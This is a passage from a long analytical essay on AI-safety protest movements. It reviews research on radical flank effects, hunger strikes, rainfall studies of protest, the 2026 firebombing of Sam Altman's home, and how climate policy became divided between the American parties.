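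The researchers also looked at why support rose. When the other group used radical tactics, participants thought the moderate group's tactics were milder (14.94 on the 100-point scale, against 19.14) and identified more with the group (59.02, against 53.78), as contrast predicts. But the researchers measured these attitudes without manipulating them, so some participants may have identified with the group because they already supported it. Participants also thought other people would be more supportive of the moderate group. Once the researchers accounted for this, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative, which suggests that some assimilation also occurred but contrast outweighed it.

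The effect did not depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents. That is mildly encouraging for a movement that wants support from both parties, but the study did not include politicians or news channels, so it can't show what happens once they try to influence people's opinions.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favoured contrast. Participants read about the moderate group minutes after the radical one, and the descriptions made clear that the two were separate organisations. In real life, someone might hear about a blockade in March and a petition in June, and remember only that both were about the climate. Opponents can also tell the public that the two groups are the same.

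### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best-known test outside the laboratory used Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, as the radical group and Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organisation, as the moderate one. Just Stop Oil members climbed onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it could pay the polling company YouGov to survey 1,741 people just before the blockade. Afterwards, 1,415 of them answered the questions again. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) later published the study in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

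In Social Change Lab's early write-up, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The UN climate conference COP27 opened the same week, so it may have caused the rise. The researchers' better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose most also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. If the conference had caused this by making people care more about the climate generally, those people would probably also have become keener on climate policies, but they didn't.

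This is reasonable evidence, but people were not randomly assigned to hear about the blockade. Someone who read more news that week would have learned more about Just Stop Oil and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth for some other reason. The effect was also very small. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points. Even if this relationship were entirely causal, the rise in awareness would explain only about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09) of the 0.06-point rise in average support for Friends of the Earth.

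The awareness figures are doubtful too. After the blockade, about 92% of people said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, but about 60% also said they had heard of an organisation that did not exist. One commenter worried that the survey had really measured people's desire to seem well informed about the environment. Comparing each person's answers before and after the blockade removes much of that problem, but some remains if the first survey made people want to seem better informed in the second. The survey also described the two groups one after the other, which may have increased the contrast between them. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth.

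Social Change Lab has a stake in the answer. Its director, Sam Nadel, cited the study in The Guardian's *What next for climate activism* to argue that radical groups still had a role after Just Stop Oil stopped its protests. Three of the study's four authors worked with Social Change Lab, including Cathy Rogers, who told Transformer that AI campaigners could learn from the climate movement's variety of tactics. The fourth was Simpson, so the study is not a fully independent check on his experiments. But the researchers published their plan in advance, shared their data and reported awkward results, including the one about the organisation that did not exist.

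Just Stop Oil is also the wrong model for most AI groups. Its supporters told a researcher writing in Waging Nonviolence (2023) that they thought their moderate demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, balanced their radical methods. Combining a moderate demand with radical methods helped moderate groups most in Simpson's experiments, but PauseAI does roughly the reverse, pursuing a radical demand with moderate methods.

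### Attempts to find the effect again

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger effect in one study and no clear effect in another. In the former, 485 people in Britain were given an invented news article about students protesting against a university's cuts to its green catering. One group demonstrated peacefully and emailed staff and students. Depending on the version, a second group either did much the same or harassed people who wouldn't sign its petition and injured a security guard. Support for the first group was 3.36 out of 7 when the second was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent, a difference of 0.50 standard deviations.

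That looks like a strong contrast effect, but participants rated the peaceful group as slightly *more* extreme when the other group was violent (2.32 versus 2.08). In Simpson's experiments, the moderate group gained support and seemed less radical. If both sets of results are right, contrast can't work only by making moderates look milder. Perhaps the British participants wanted to support some group and found only one acceptable.

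In their other study, Dasch and colleagues described a campaign against fracking to 455 Americans. Support for the peaceful group rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, or 0.16 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. But 0.16 is very close to what Simpson found, and with about 150 people in each group, the study was too small to reliably detect an effect of that size. Participants who already sympathised with environmental aims did become significantly more supportive of the peaceful group, while those who didn't sympathise barely changed. The test of whether the effect differed between these two sets of people was inconclusive.

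The violent group in the American study scored lower when it appeared beside a peaceful group (1.91) than beside another violent one (2.70). So contrast with a moderate group can reduce support for a radical one, even when it does little to help the moderates.

Kane's *Replication of The Radical Flank* (2025) repeated the catering study and found almost no effect (0.03 standard deviations). The replication had only 127 participants, all American, and has not been peer reviewed. Its margin of error was about 0.35 either way, so the result suggests that the original estimate of 0.50 was too high but is compatible with an effect of 0.14. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 requires about 800 people in each group being compared.

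The largest experiment met that standard and found no evidence that extreme protests increased support for a moderate climate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation*, a preprint, tested a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, who read about a peaceful march, an occupied office building, blocked public transport, damaged infrastructure, or none of these. The more extreme the action, the more support the activists lost. If the five conditions were equal in size, each had about 1,600 participants, so an effect like Simpson's should have been easy to detect.

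The French result is the best reason to doubt that the positive effect is general. It doesn't show that Simpson's results were due to chance, since the French study used different participants and protests, and its comparison group had read about no protest.

A German experiment also found no effect on support for moderates. In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) gave 1,698 people a report of a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. Some read that the protesters stood in a park, and others that they blocked the street. Support for the action was 8.0 on an 11-point scale for the park protest and 5.9 for the blockade, but feelings towards Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, hardly differed between the two groups. The researchers recruited people through social media and their own email lists, so the sample was more male and left-wing than Germany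 as a whole.

Germans had also spent over a year reading about activists who glued themselves to roads, and one more article may not change anyone's mind about such well-known groups. Almost a quarter of those who read about the protest in the park later said that it had blocked the street. Simpson and Dasch instead used groups that nobody had heard of, so participants had only a few sentences to judge them by. This might explain some of the disagreement between the studies, though Friends of the Earth was already famous when its support rose.

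These experiments found little sign that moderates lose support, but the evidence on whole movements is mixed. The French participants became less willing to join the climate movement. But in two smaller studies, described in Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund and colleagues found that blockades and spray paint reduced support for the activists who used them but not for the wider movement.

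### Distancing, violence and legitimacy

Moderates can influence whether radicals help them. *They're going too far*, a preprint reporting an experiment on 1,407 Austrian adults, found that a moderate climate group gained from having radicals in the movement only when it actively distanced itself from their actions, not when it endorsed them. When the group distanced itself, participants saw it as less radical and identified with it more. This result fits Simpson's account of contrast better than Dasch's catering study does.

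The moderate groups in Simpson's experiments neither endorsed nor condemned anyone, and still gained a little support. So distancing may not be necessary when a description makes the difference between groups obvious. It probably matters more when an audience can't tell the groups apart or an opponent is trying to blur the difference. Distancing can also start quarrels inside a movement. The Austrian participants were not activists, so they had no reason to care about such quarrels.

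A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen looked at when radical groups raise support for moderate ones and when they lower it. According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, the review found that radical groups usually do one or the other, and that many studies report a rise. Support for moderates can rise even if the public doesn't like the radicals, as long as people can understand their concerns and don't think their actions cross a moral line. Violence makes a negative effect more likely, and the resulting backlash can spread to moderates.

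The finding that radical groups usually change support for moderate ones is hard to reconcile with the French and German experiments. Journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect, so a review of published work may make the effect look more common than it is.

The warning about violence also seems to conflict with the experiments, in which moderate groups gained support when presented alongside radicals who threw stones or injured a guard. One possible explanation is that the radicals and their victims were fictional. Dasch and colleagues cite a study of Barcelona in which a real riot reduced support for the whole anti-austerity movement. A real riot gets days of television coverage, and politicians demand that moderates say where they stand. AI campaigners would be rash to conclude from these experiments that the Molotov cocktail thrown at Altman's home helped moderate groups.

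The moral line may also differ between countries. Hendrik Meyer, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, told Climate Matters that blocking roads in Germany may offend people in the way violence does elsewhere, because Germans care so much about their cars. Blocking the door of an AI company inconveniences far fewer people than blocking a road. Social Change Lab suspected that the choice of target mattered, since an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign against oil depots had increased people's willingness to act and the motorway blockade had not.

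### What this means for AI groups

No experiment on flank effects seems to have used AI groups. In 2023 *Go Mobilize* noted that nobody had done significant research on whether AI protests work, and there is still nothing comparable to the climate studies. AI campaigners therefore have to rely on results from movements that differ from theirs in important ways.

Most of the movement's radical groups, including MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI, have radical demands but not radical tactics. Simpson's experiments are the only ones described here that varied demands separately from tactics, and the demands had no significant effect on support for moderates. People who say that MIRI's call for a halt makes Encode's reporting law look moderate may be right, but this research isn't evidence for that, or for tlevin's view that the call does harm. Stop AI's blockades are closer to what the researchers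 tested, but the group has few members and gets much less attention than Just Stop Oil did.

The contrast also works only if the audience can tell the groups apart. Social Change Lab thought the effect might work best in a large movement, like the climate movement, where the differences are clear. Few voters could say how Encode differs from PauseAI. Coxon's rally and Stop AI's blockade took place outside the same building on the same day, and someone who saw ten seconds of news footage could easily have taken them for one event. Opponents have reason to encourage the confusion, as OpenAI's Lehane did when he blamed "doomers" in general for the attack on Altman's home.

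If what counts as radical depends on the audience, then it has changed since 2023. A PauseAI march can hardly make Amodei's call for a slowdown look moderate by comparison if PauseAI and Amodei want much the same thing, but a demand for a complete ban on recursive self-improvement still might.

All these studies measured ordinary people's opinions, whereas tlevin and Akash were arguing about officials. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* tested an effect that doesn't depend on the public, using a mathematical model and an online experiment in which companies face a confrontational activist and a cooperative one. The more harm the confrontational activist could do, the more the companies offered to work with the cooperative one. Similarly, Anthropic might adopt more of the safeguards that Redwood Research proposes if that protected it from Stop AI. But four arrests at an entrance did almost no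 harm to a company worth $1.7 trillion, and Stop AI might not leave it alone just because it had adopted some cheap safeguards.

An experiment could test the effect on public opinion fairly cheaply. Participants would read about an AI group that wants either a reporting law or a worldwide halt, and that either marches or blocks doors. They would then rate a moderate group modelled on Encode. The experiment would need about 3,200 participants to compare any two of the four versions reliably. Asking half of them about the moderate group a week later would show whether contrast survives the delay that Simpson and colleagues worried about. The experiment could also test a demand as extreme as airstrikes on data centres.

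Until then, the most practical advice for moderate AI groups, based on the Austrian result, is not to endorse radical actions and to say so when they disapprove. PauseAI could point to its own rule against illegal protest when reporters ask about Stop AI. It is less clear whether Encode should publicly reject MIRI's demand for a halt. The Austrian moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions but not their goals, and some of Encode's own supporters may want a halt too.

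## What protest achieves, and what violence costs

Stop AI's members blocked Anthropic's entrance to get the company to stop building more powerful AI, not to make Encode look reasonable. Most other protesters outside AI companies have asked for something similar. It is fairly easy to find out how many people came and what they asked for, but much harder to tell whether they achieved anything.

### Protests against AI companies in 2025 and 2026

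On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He called on the company's managers and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a similar fast outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025), Trazzi stopped after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat, while Reichstadter and Sheremet continued.

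Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days. Business Insider and The Verge covered the strikes, but neither of the targeted companies responded, according to Morgan (2026). Reichstadter later told Morgan in an interview that he wasn't trying to reach everybody and wanted "a viable coalition of individuals who are willing to push back". By that standard the strikes did a little better, since Trazzi went on to organise Stop the AI Race.

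The marches of 2026 were larger than earlier ones but still small. In February, more than 300 people with a wide mix of causes walked through London. In March, Stop the AI Race brought nearly 200 people to Anthropic's office according to Futurism, though Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives a range from a few dozen to a couple of hundred. They went on to OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, and wanted each chief executive to promise publicly to pause if all the others did. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

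A chief executive can easily accept that demand, because it requires no action until rivals agree. In September, Amodei and Altman backed a slowdown close to what the marchers had wanted. But they did so half a year after the march and very soon after Coxon resigned, so the resignation probably mattered more. The protests may have encouraged employees such as Coxon to speak out, though nobody has shown that they did.

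The autumn's protests were more confrontational. Pull the Plug interrupted the Nvidia executive's dinner speech in London, and Stop AI blocked Anthropic's entrance on the day its shares began trading. The lawful rally there drew more than 100 people, and others gathered outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York. David Krueger of the nonprofit Evitable, quoted in IBTimes UK, doubted that the rally would influence Anthropic's employees. The company had already acknowledged in its share prospectus that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe. Coxon told AFP that only political action would slow the companies down (*"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés*, 2026). If he is right, a rally outside a company's office helps mainly when politicians hear about it.

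Elliot Callender's hunger strike began four days later. He wanted Anthropic to stop using AI to improve AI, to spend its money lobbying for a treaty between two countries (presumably the United States and China), and to warn its users directly about its product. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reports that he also urged Californians to ask their governor for a legislative session on the subject, and that a second person joined him. Callender said it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if he had to fast for more than 40 days. Pho reported that he was still fasting on 2 December, so he had presumably not got what he asked for.

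Hunger strikers have usually put the most pressure on governments that held them in prison. British ministers force-fed suffragettes, and in 1913 Parliament passed a law that let prisons release weakened hunger strikers and rearrest them once they recovered, because a death in custody would have created a martyr. Anthropic is not holding Callender, so many people might see his hunger as his own choice, even if they agree with him about AI.

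### The activist's dilemma

Callender's plan depends on publicity, and newspapers are more interested in a hunger strike than in leafleting. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff describe how extreme protests can bring attention to a movement and put pressure on institutions, but also tend to reduce popular support for it.

The researchers ran six experiments on protests about subjects including animal rights, abortion and Donald Trump. Some participants learned about a moderate protest, and others about a more extreme one, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. People supported the movement less when its protest was more extreme, largely regardless of their politics. They tended to find the extreme actions immoral, so they felt less sympathy for the activists and identified with them less. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive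 of the cause itself.

The last result is the most worrying for AI campaigners. A blockade by Stop AI could win Encode a few supporters, but Encode's reporting law may still lose votes if people come to care less about the danger.

A hunger strike might avoid part of the dilemma because it hurts almost nobody except the person fasting, unlike a blocked highway, which makes strangers late for work. It can still put people off if they think the striker is unwell or trying to blackmail the company, and the experiments provide little evidence about how common that reaction is.

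### Does disruption damage the cause?

Studies disagree about whether extreme climate protests reduce support for climate policies as well as for the protesters. In the large French experiment, they reduced both. But Social Change Lab's polling found no loss of support for climate policies after Just Stop Oil's motorway blockade, and in the two studies by Nylund and colleagues (2025), support fell only for the groups responsible. Colin Davis, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, described similar results in 2022. His team's critical descriptions of protesters made people like them less but had no effect on support for their demands.

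Attacks on artworks are a good test of disruptive protest because they annoy many people and have little to do with the climate. In October 2022, two Just Stop Oil supporters threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. Soon afterwards, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans how actions such as stopping commuter traffic and damaging art affected their support for efforts to address climate change. Of those surveyed, 46% said the actions reduced their support, 13% said they increased it, and 40% said they made no difference.

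The survey is weak evidence of a serious backlash, because it asked people to explain their own opinions, which they do badly. Someone who dislikes soup-throwers can show it by choosing "less", even if he would still vote for the same climate laws. If nearly half the country had become less supportive of climate action, ordinary polls should have shown a sharp drop, and they didn't. Davis's experiments are better evidence, because his team compared people who had read different descriptions and never asked them to guess what had changed their minds.

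Most people made up their minds about climate change years ago, which may be why one unpleasant protest seldom changes their views. They have thought much less about whether AI could kill everyone, and many may first hear of the idea from a news report about Stop AI. AI campaigners should therefore probably worry more about the activist's dilemma than climate campaigners do.

### Rained-off protests

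These experiments mostly measure what people say minutes after reading about a protest. The effects of a real protest are harder to measure, because people march where support is already growing. If a county with a large march later votes the marchers' way, it might have done so without them. Researchers can compare it with a county of similar income, racial makeup and voting history, but the two may differ in ways nobody has measured.

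Some economists have used the weather to get around this. Rain keeps people at home, and whether it rains on a given day is close to random. Suppose two similar counties plan rallies and a downpour ruins one. If the counties vote differently at the next election, the rally is a likely reason. Researchers measure how unusual the rain was for that place and date, so that differences between rainy and dry regions don't distort the comparison.

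The strongest of these studies is probably *Do Political Protests Matter?* by Madestam and colleagues (2013), which examined the conservative Tea Party movement's rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain that day cut the Republicans' vote share in later congressional elections by about 1.6 percentage points. The Democrats did not gain votes where it rained, so the rallies probably worked by getting conservatives to vote and converted few people. The researchers estimated that each extra protester brought in about 12.6 Republican votes, with an uncertainty range of roughly 4 to 21.

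Madestam and colleagues also checked whether their method would find effects that could not be real. Rain on the day of the rallies did not predict how counties had voted in 2008, before the rallies. They then repeated the calculation using rain on 627 other dates, and hardly any showed as large an apparent effect as the day of the rallies.

Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) did the same for the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. In surveys from 1977 to 1993, people were less keen on environmental spending in places where it had rained that day. The difference was clear among people who were under 20 at the time of the protests, but across the whole population it could have been chance. Rain that day also predicted more birth defects about ten years later, while rain on other days did not. The researchers think weaker demonstrations led to weaker environmental protection. But of the five pollutants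 they studied, only carbon monoxide showed a significant difference, so it isn't clear how the protests could have prevented birth defects.

Other studies have weaker designs. Larreboure and González (2021) found that the Women's March of 2017 helped women candidates, but rain had not predicted how many people marched, so they used an algorithm to pick out weather conditions that did. The more combinations an algorithm tries, the more likely it is to find one that works by chance. Klein Teeselink and Melios (2021) found that the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 helped the Democrats. But when they tested nine periods without those protests, the weather in six of them also appeared to affect the vote. They suggested this was because wet weeks tend to follow wet weeks. That may be right, but it means their result can't show that the protests changed votes.

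Averaging the Tea Party and Women's March results suggests that when an extra 1% of a county's people march, their side's vote share rises by about 12 percentage points. If two similar studies had found no effect and were never published, including them would roughly halve that average, and the result could easily be due to chance. Still, large peaceful protests probably help the people who organise them.

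These protests were nationwide and took place in the United States, and a good part of the public already agreed with them. AI protests have been much smaller. If each of the 300 marchers in London had produced 12.6 votes, the total would have been about 3,800 across the United Kingdom, where no major party was offering a pause. A few hundred protesters can still matter if company employees listen to them or a newspaper reports what they said, but the rainfall studies don't measure either effect.

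### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow compared peaceful and violent Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He found that counties near peaceful protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more of the vote. Violence by protesters had the opposite effect. He estimated that in 1968 it moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans, enough to tip the election to Richard Nixon.

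Wasow attributes this to news coverage. Newspapers and members of Congress talked about civil rights when protesters were peaceful, especially when police or vigilantes attacked them, but about crime and disorder when protesters were violent. Both kinds of protest got attention, which fits the activist's dilemma, but attention to crime and disorder helped the movement's opponents.

Wasow's evidence on violence is stronger than his evidence on peaceful protest. For peaceful protest, he compared counties near protests with similar counties elsewhere, so the counties near protests may already have been moving towards the Democrats. For violence, he used rain in April 1968, when riots broke out in more than 100 cities after the murder of Martin Luther King. This design is better, but it depends on a single month and gives imprecise estimates, including a loss of 5.6 points with a margin of error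 of nearly 5 points either way. Nixon won the popular vote by less than one point, so a small shift could have decided the election, but it is hard to be confident that the riots did.

The riots were also largely an outburst of grief and anger, and no organisation had chosen them as a tactic. Violence does not always turn voters against the rioters' interests. Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) studied the 1992 Los Angeles riot, which followed the acquittal of police officers who had beaten Rodney King, and found that both Black and white local voters became more supportive of spending on public schools. Perhaps the riot made them notice a problem the city could do something about.

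Experiments on the whole support Wasow. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined 16 studies, 14 of them experiments, and found that people supported a movement more when its protests were non-violent than when they were violent. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations in published studies, roughly equivalent to raising support from 50% to 65%, and 0.22 in dissertations and conference papers, roughly equivalent to raising it from 50% to 59%. Journals' preference for striking results could explain the gap, though it disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the protests. The comparison shows only that non-violent protest wins more support than violent protest, so a non-violent protest could still win less support than no protest at all.

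### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. They also say he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives, and that he had written against AI companies. Within two days, police arrested two other people over shots fired at Altman's house, but released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama.

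Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. He also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. The city's district attorney called the attack an attempt on Altman's life. Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She says he was suffering from acute psychosis and told the court that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. But the prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, according to Courthouse News.

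*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were looking for a woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have helped him, though the call alone is weak evidence of that. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that his diagnosis could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyers were not pursuing this for the time being.

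Some online commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) describes a weaker connection. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which, the group said, contained an explicit call to violence. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", which could refer to violence or to peaceful action. He was blunter in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, where KRDO reports that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

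PauseAI condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). OpenAI thanked the police and said that robust debate was part of a healthy democracy. Others in Silicon Valley reacted more harshly and accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

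Many people outside the industry were pleased by the attack. Transformer collected Reddit and Instagram comments in which people, often under their full names, joked about it and asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail. Campaigners who fear extinction were therefore much less tolerant of the attack than some people who merely dislike technology billionaires. But people who celebrate online are a small and unusual part of the public, so their comments aren't evidence that the attack won AI campaigners any support.

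The effect on wider opinion is hard to measure because researchers can't predict an attack like this and would need a poll that happened to be running that week. PauseAI's sign-ups doubled three months later, after the Hugging Face break-in, so any harm to its recruitment didn't last, though sign-ups might have grown faster without the attack.

The firebombing immediately distracted from peaceful advocacy. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, was travelling to Washington that week for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, reporters wanted to ask her about the firebomb, she told Fortune (2026), and she had to spend part of the week explaining that her organisation opposes attempted murder.

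### Whether talk of extinction invites violence

Lehane blamed "doomers" for the attack, and there is a serious argument behind the accusation. If a company is about to kill everyone, hurting one person to stop it can look like self-defence. Transformer compares this with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. A young man who believes the warning about AI and knows no other way to act on it might conclude that he ought to use violence.

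Campaigners have sometimes made that conclusion easier to reach. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. The remark is hard to defend even as a figure of speech, though he made it before the attack and nothing suggests that Moreno-Gama heard it.

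The usual reply is that warnings of catastrophe seldom lead to violence. Climate campaigners have said for decades that the planet is in danger, and as Transformer points out, this has not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect. Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he was psychotic. If so, he might have fixated on another danger if he had never heard of AI. Altman himself also signed the statement on extinction risk, so the warning doesn't come only from campaigners.

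That reply is mostly right, but some danger remains. The video makers campaigning for a slowdown have more than 300 million subscribers between them. If hearing about extinction made one listener in 100 million violent, a campaign that reached them all would lead to about three attacks. That rate is invented, and the estimate leaves out anyone whom a lawful campaign persuades not to act alone. Still, a campaigner who believes that her warning is true and that nearly everyone who hears it will behave well has a reason to choose her words carefully.

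Toning down the message may not help with people who already believe it. In late 2025 Stop AI chose a new leader, who worried that frightened people "just kind of shut down", and the group began to talk less exclusively about extinction. Morgan reports that a co-founder, who apparently disliked the change, stormed out of a planning meeting that November. The group later said it could not find him and that he might be a danger to himself or others. It said it had warned the AI companies' security staff, though it knew of no specific threat. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. In a public appeal, Stop AI told him that its members cared about him and that he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from.

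Campaigners can say that AI might kill everyone without calling a named person a murderer, and they can tell listeners what to do next. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet than violence. This is plausible, but if Moreno-Gama did attack the house, having an outlet was not enough to stop him. He had access to PauseAI's server for two years, and his lawyer told Newsday that he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures".

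Attacking people is wrong whether or not it works. But someone who accepts the trolley argument thinks the usual rule doesn't apply when killing one person would save many. Campaigners therefore also need to show him that his plan wouldn't save them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to let them continue the same research. Altman was back within five days. Losing him did not stop OpenAI, and a dozen other companies in several countries were working on the same technology.

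The people who most want a halt think it needs laws and a treaty. A legislator who supports a halt after a firebombing has to explain why she isn't giving in to terrorists, and an attack on a country's engineers gives officials in Beijing no reason to trust that country more. Companies would respond with guards and locked doors, making it harder for protesters to talk to employees, some of whom share their fears. Violence might frighten a few researchers into resigning, but Coxon's colleagues could listen to him partly because he hadn't made anyone afraid.

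## What happens when a cause becomes attached to one party

Halting AI development would require laws and a treaty, which in the United States usually need votes from both Republicans and Democrats. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Many campaigners therefore worry about partisan sorting, in which opinion on an issue comes to line up with party membership.

Sorting by party often starts with an apparent success, when prominent members of one party take up an issue that worries voters in both. Journalists quote them because they are famous and keen to talk, and soon most stories on the subject mention that party. Voters in the other party may know little about the subject, but they see who is raising the alarm, and some decide that the issue isn't for people like them. Political scientists call such signals elite cues. They mostly influence the leaders' own voters, but they can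 also push the other party's voters the opposite way.

When a cause becomes attached to one party, supporting it becomes politically risky for the other party's politicians. A Republican senator who warned about superintelligence in 2025 risked very little. If his voters come to see it as a Democratic subject, a primary challenger can accuse him of working for Bernie Sanders. He stops mentioning it, his voters hear only Democrats talk about it, and the next Republican who considers speaking up faces an even greater risk.

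### How Republicans and Democrats divided over the climate

American climate policy is the best-documented case. Before governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, Republican and Democratic voters held similar views on climate change. In 2000, Gallup found a 14-percentage-point gap between the parties in the share of people who worried about it a great deal. By 2017 the gap was 49 points, although scientists had become more certain.

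The usual explanation for Republican voters' skepticism about climate change is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks misled the public. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argued that these voters were also reacting against Democratic politicians. They used software to classify decades of news coverage and compared the results with nearly 200 opinion polls, the earliest from 1986.

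*How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, a Breakthrough Institute essay, gives many of the figures below. Politicians appeared in about a quarter of climate stories around the time of the Kyoto Protocol and in more than half by 2014. At times Democrats appeared in over half of all climate stories, while Republicans appeared in under 10%. Between 90 and 100% of the Democrats' messages supported climate science or action on emissions. The Republicans' messages were much vaguer, and under 20% of them cast doubt on the science while George W. Bush was president. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice-president, released a documentary about the climate in 2006. The next year he appeared in more than half of Fox News's stories on the subject, so a regular Fox viewer would have learned about climate change largely as something Gore believed in.

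When Democrats became more prominent in climate news, scepticism among Republican voters tended to rise afterwards. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, since Democrats may have talked most about the climate when they were close to passing laws that Republicans disliked anyway. So Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through a website for small paid tasks. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science reported more sceptical views. The result shows that the cue can have this effect, although reading it once in an online survey is very different from seeing ten years of television coverage.

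Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, reached a similar conclusion using different evidence. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more doubtful about global warming, but no more or less doubtful about evolution. Tesler also found that opinion on warming varied with politicians' rhetoric over time, between countries and in an experiment. Evolution probably differs because people get their views on it from their churches, so politicians have little influence.

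Organised denial probably still mattered. A response in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on the essay argued that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist who keeps adding caveats. Republican politicians also became more hostile, and over 40% of their messages opposed climate science or policy in Obama's second term. Merkley and Stecula themselves blame Republican leaders for not speaking up for the science earlier. But campaigners have little control over what their opponents say and more over who speaks for their side, so this research is useful to them even if it explains only part of the division.

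Members of Congress moved further apart on the environment than their voters did. In the early 1970s, when the League of Conservation Voters began scoring members on their votes, the average Democrat scored roughly 20 points higher than the average Republican. In recent years most Democrats have scored above 90% and most Republicans below 20%. The scores probably exaggerate the division, because the group chooses which votes to count. Republican senators from Montana and Idaho helped stop a sale of federal land in 2025, but their scores would barely reflect this if the group counted mostly energy votes.

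Agreeing with Democrats on climate change hurt some Republicans politically. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who supported a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary by about 70% to 30%. He had also voted to bail out the banks, so his position on climate wasn't the only reason he lost, but his colleagues could see the risk. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, appeared with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi in a 2008 advertisement calling for action on climate change. When he ran for president three years later, he called appearing in it the dumbest thing he had done in years.

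Climate policy became unstable as a result. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history in 2022, and Republicans repealed many of its subsidies in 2025. Neither bill received a single vote from the other party. Laws that one party passes alone do sometimes last, as Obama's health insurance law did in 2017, when Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. It survived partly because millions of people would have lost their insurance. A law that prevented an AI catastrophe would have no such defenders, because nobody could say that it had saved them.

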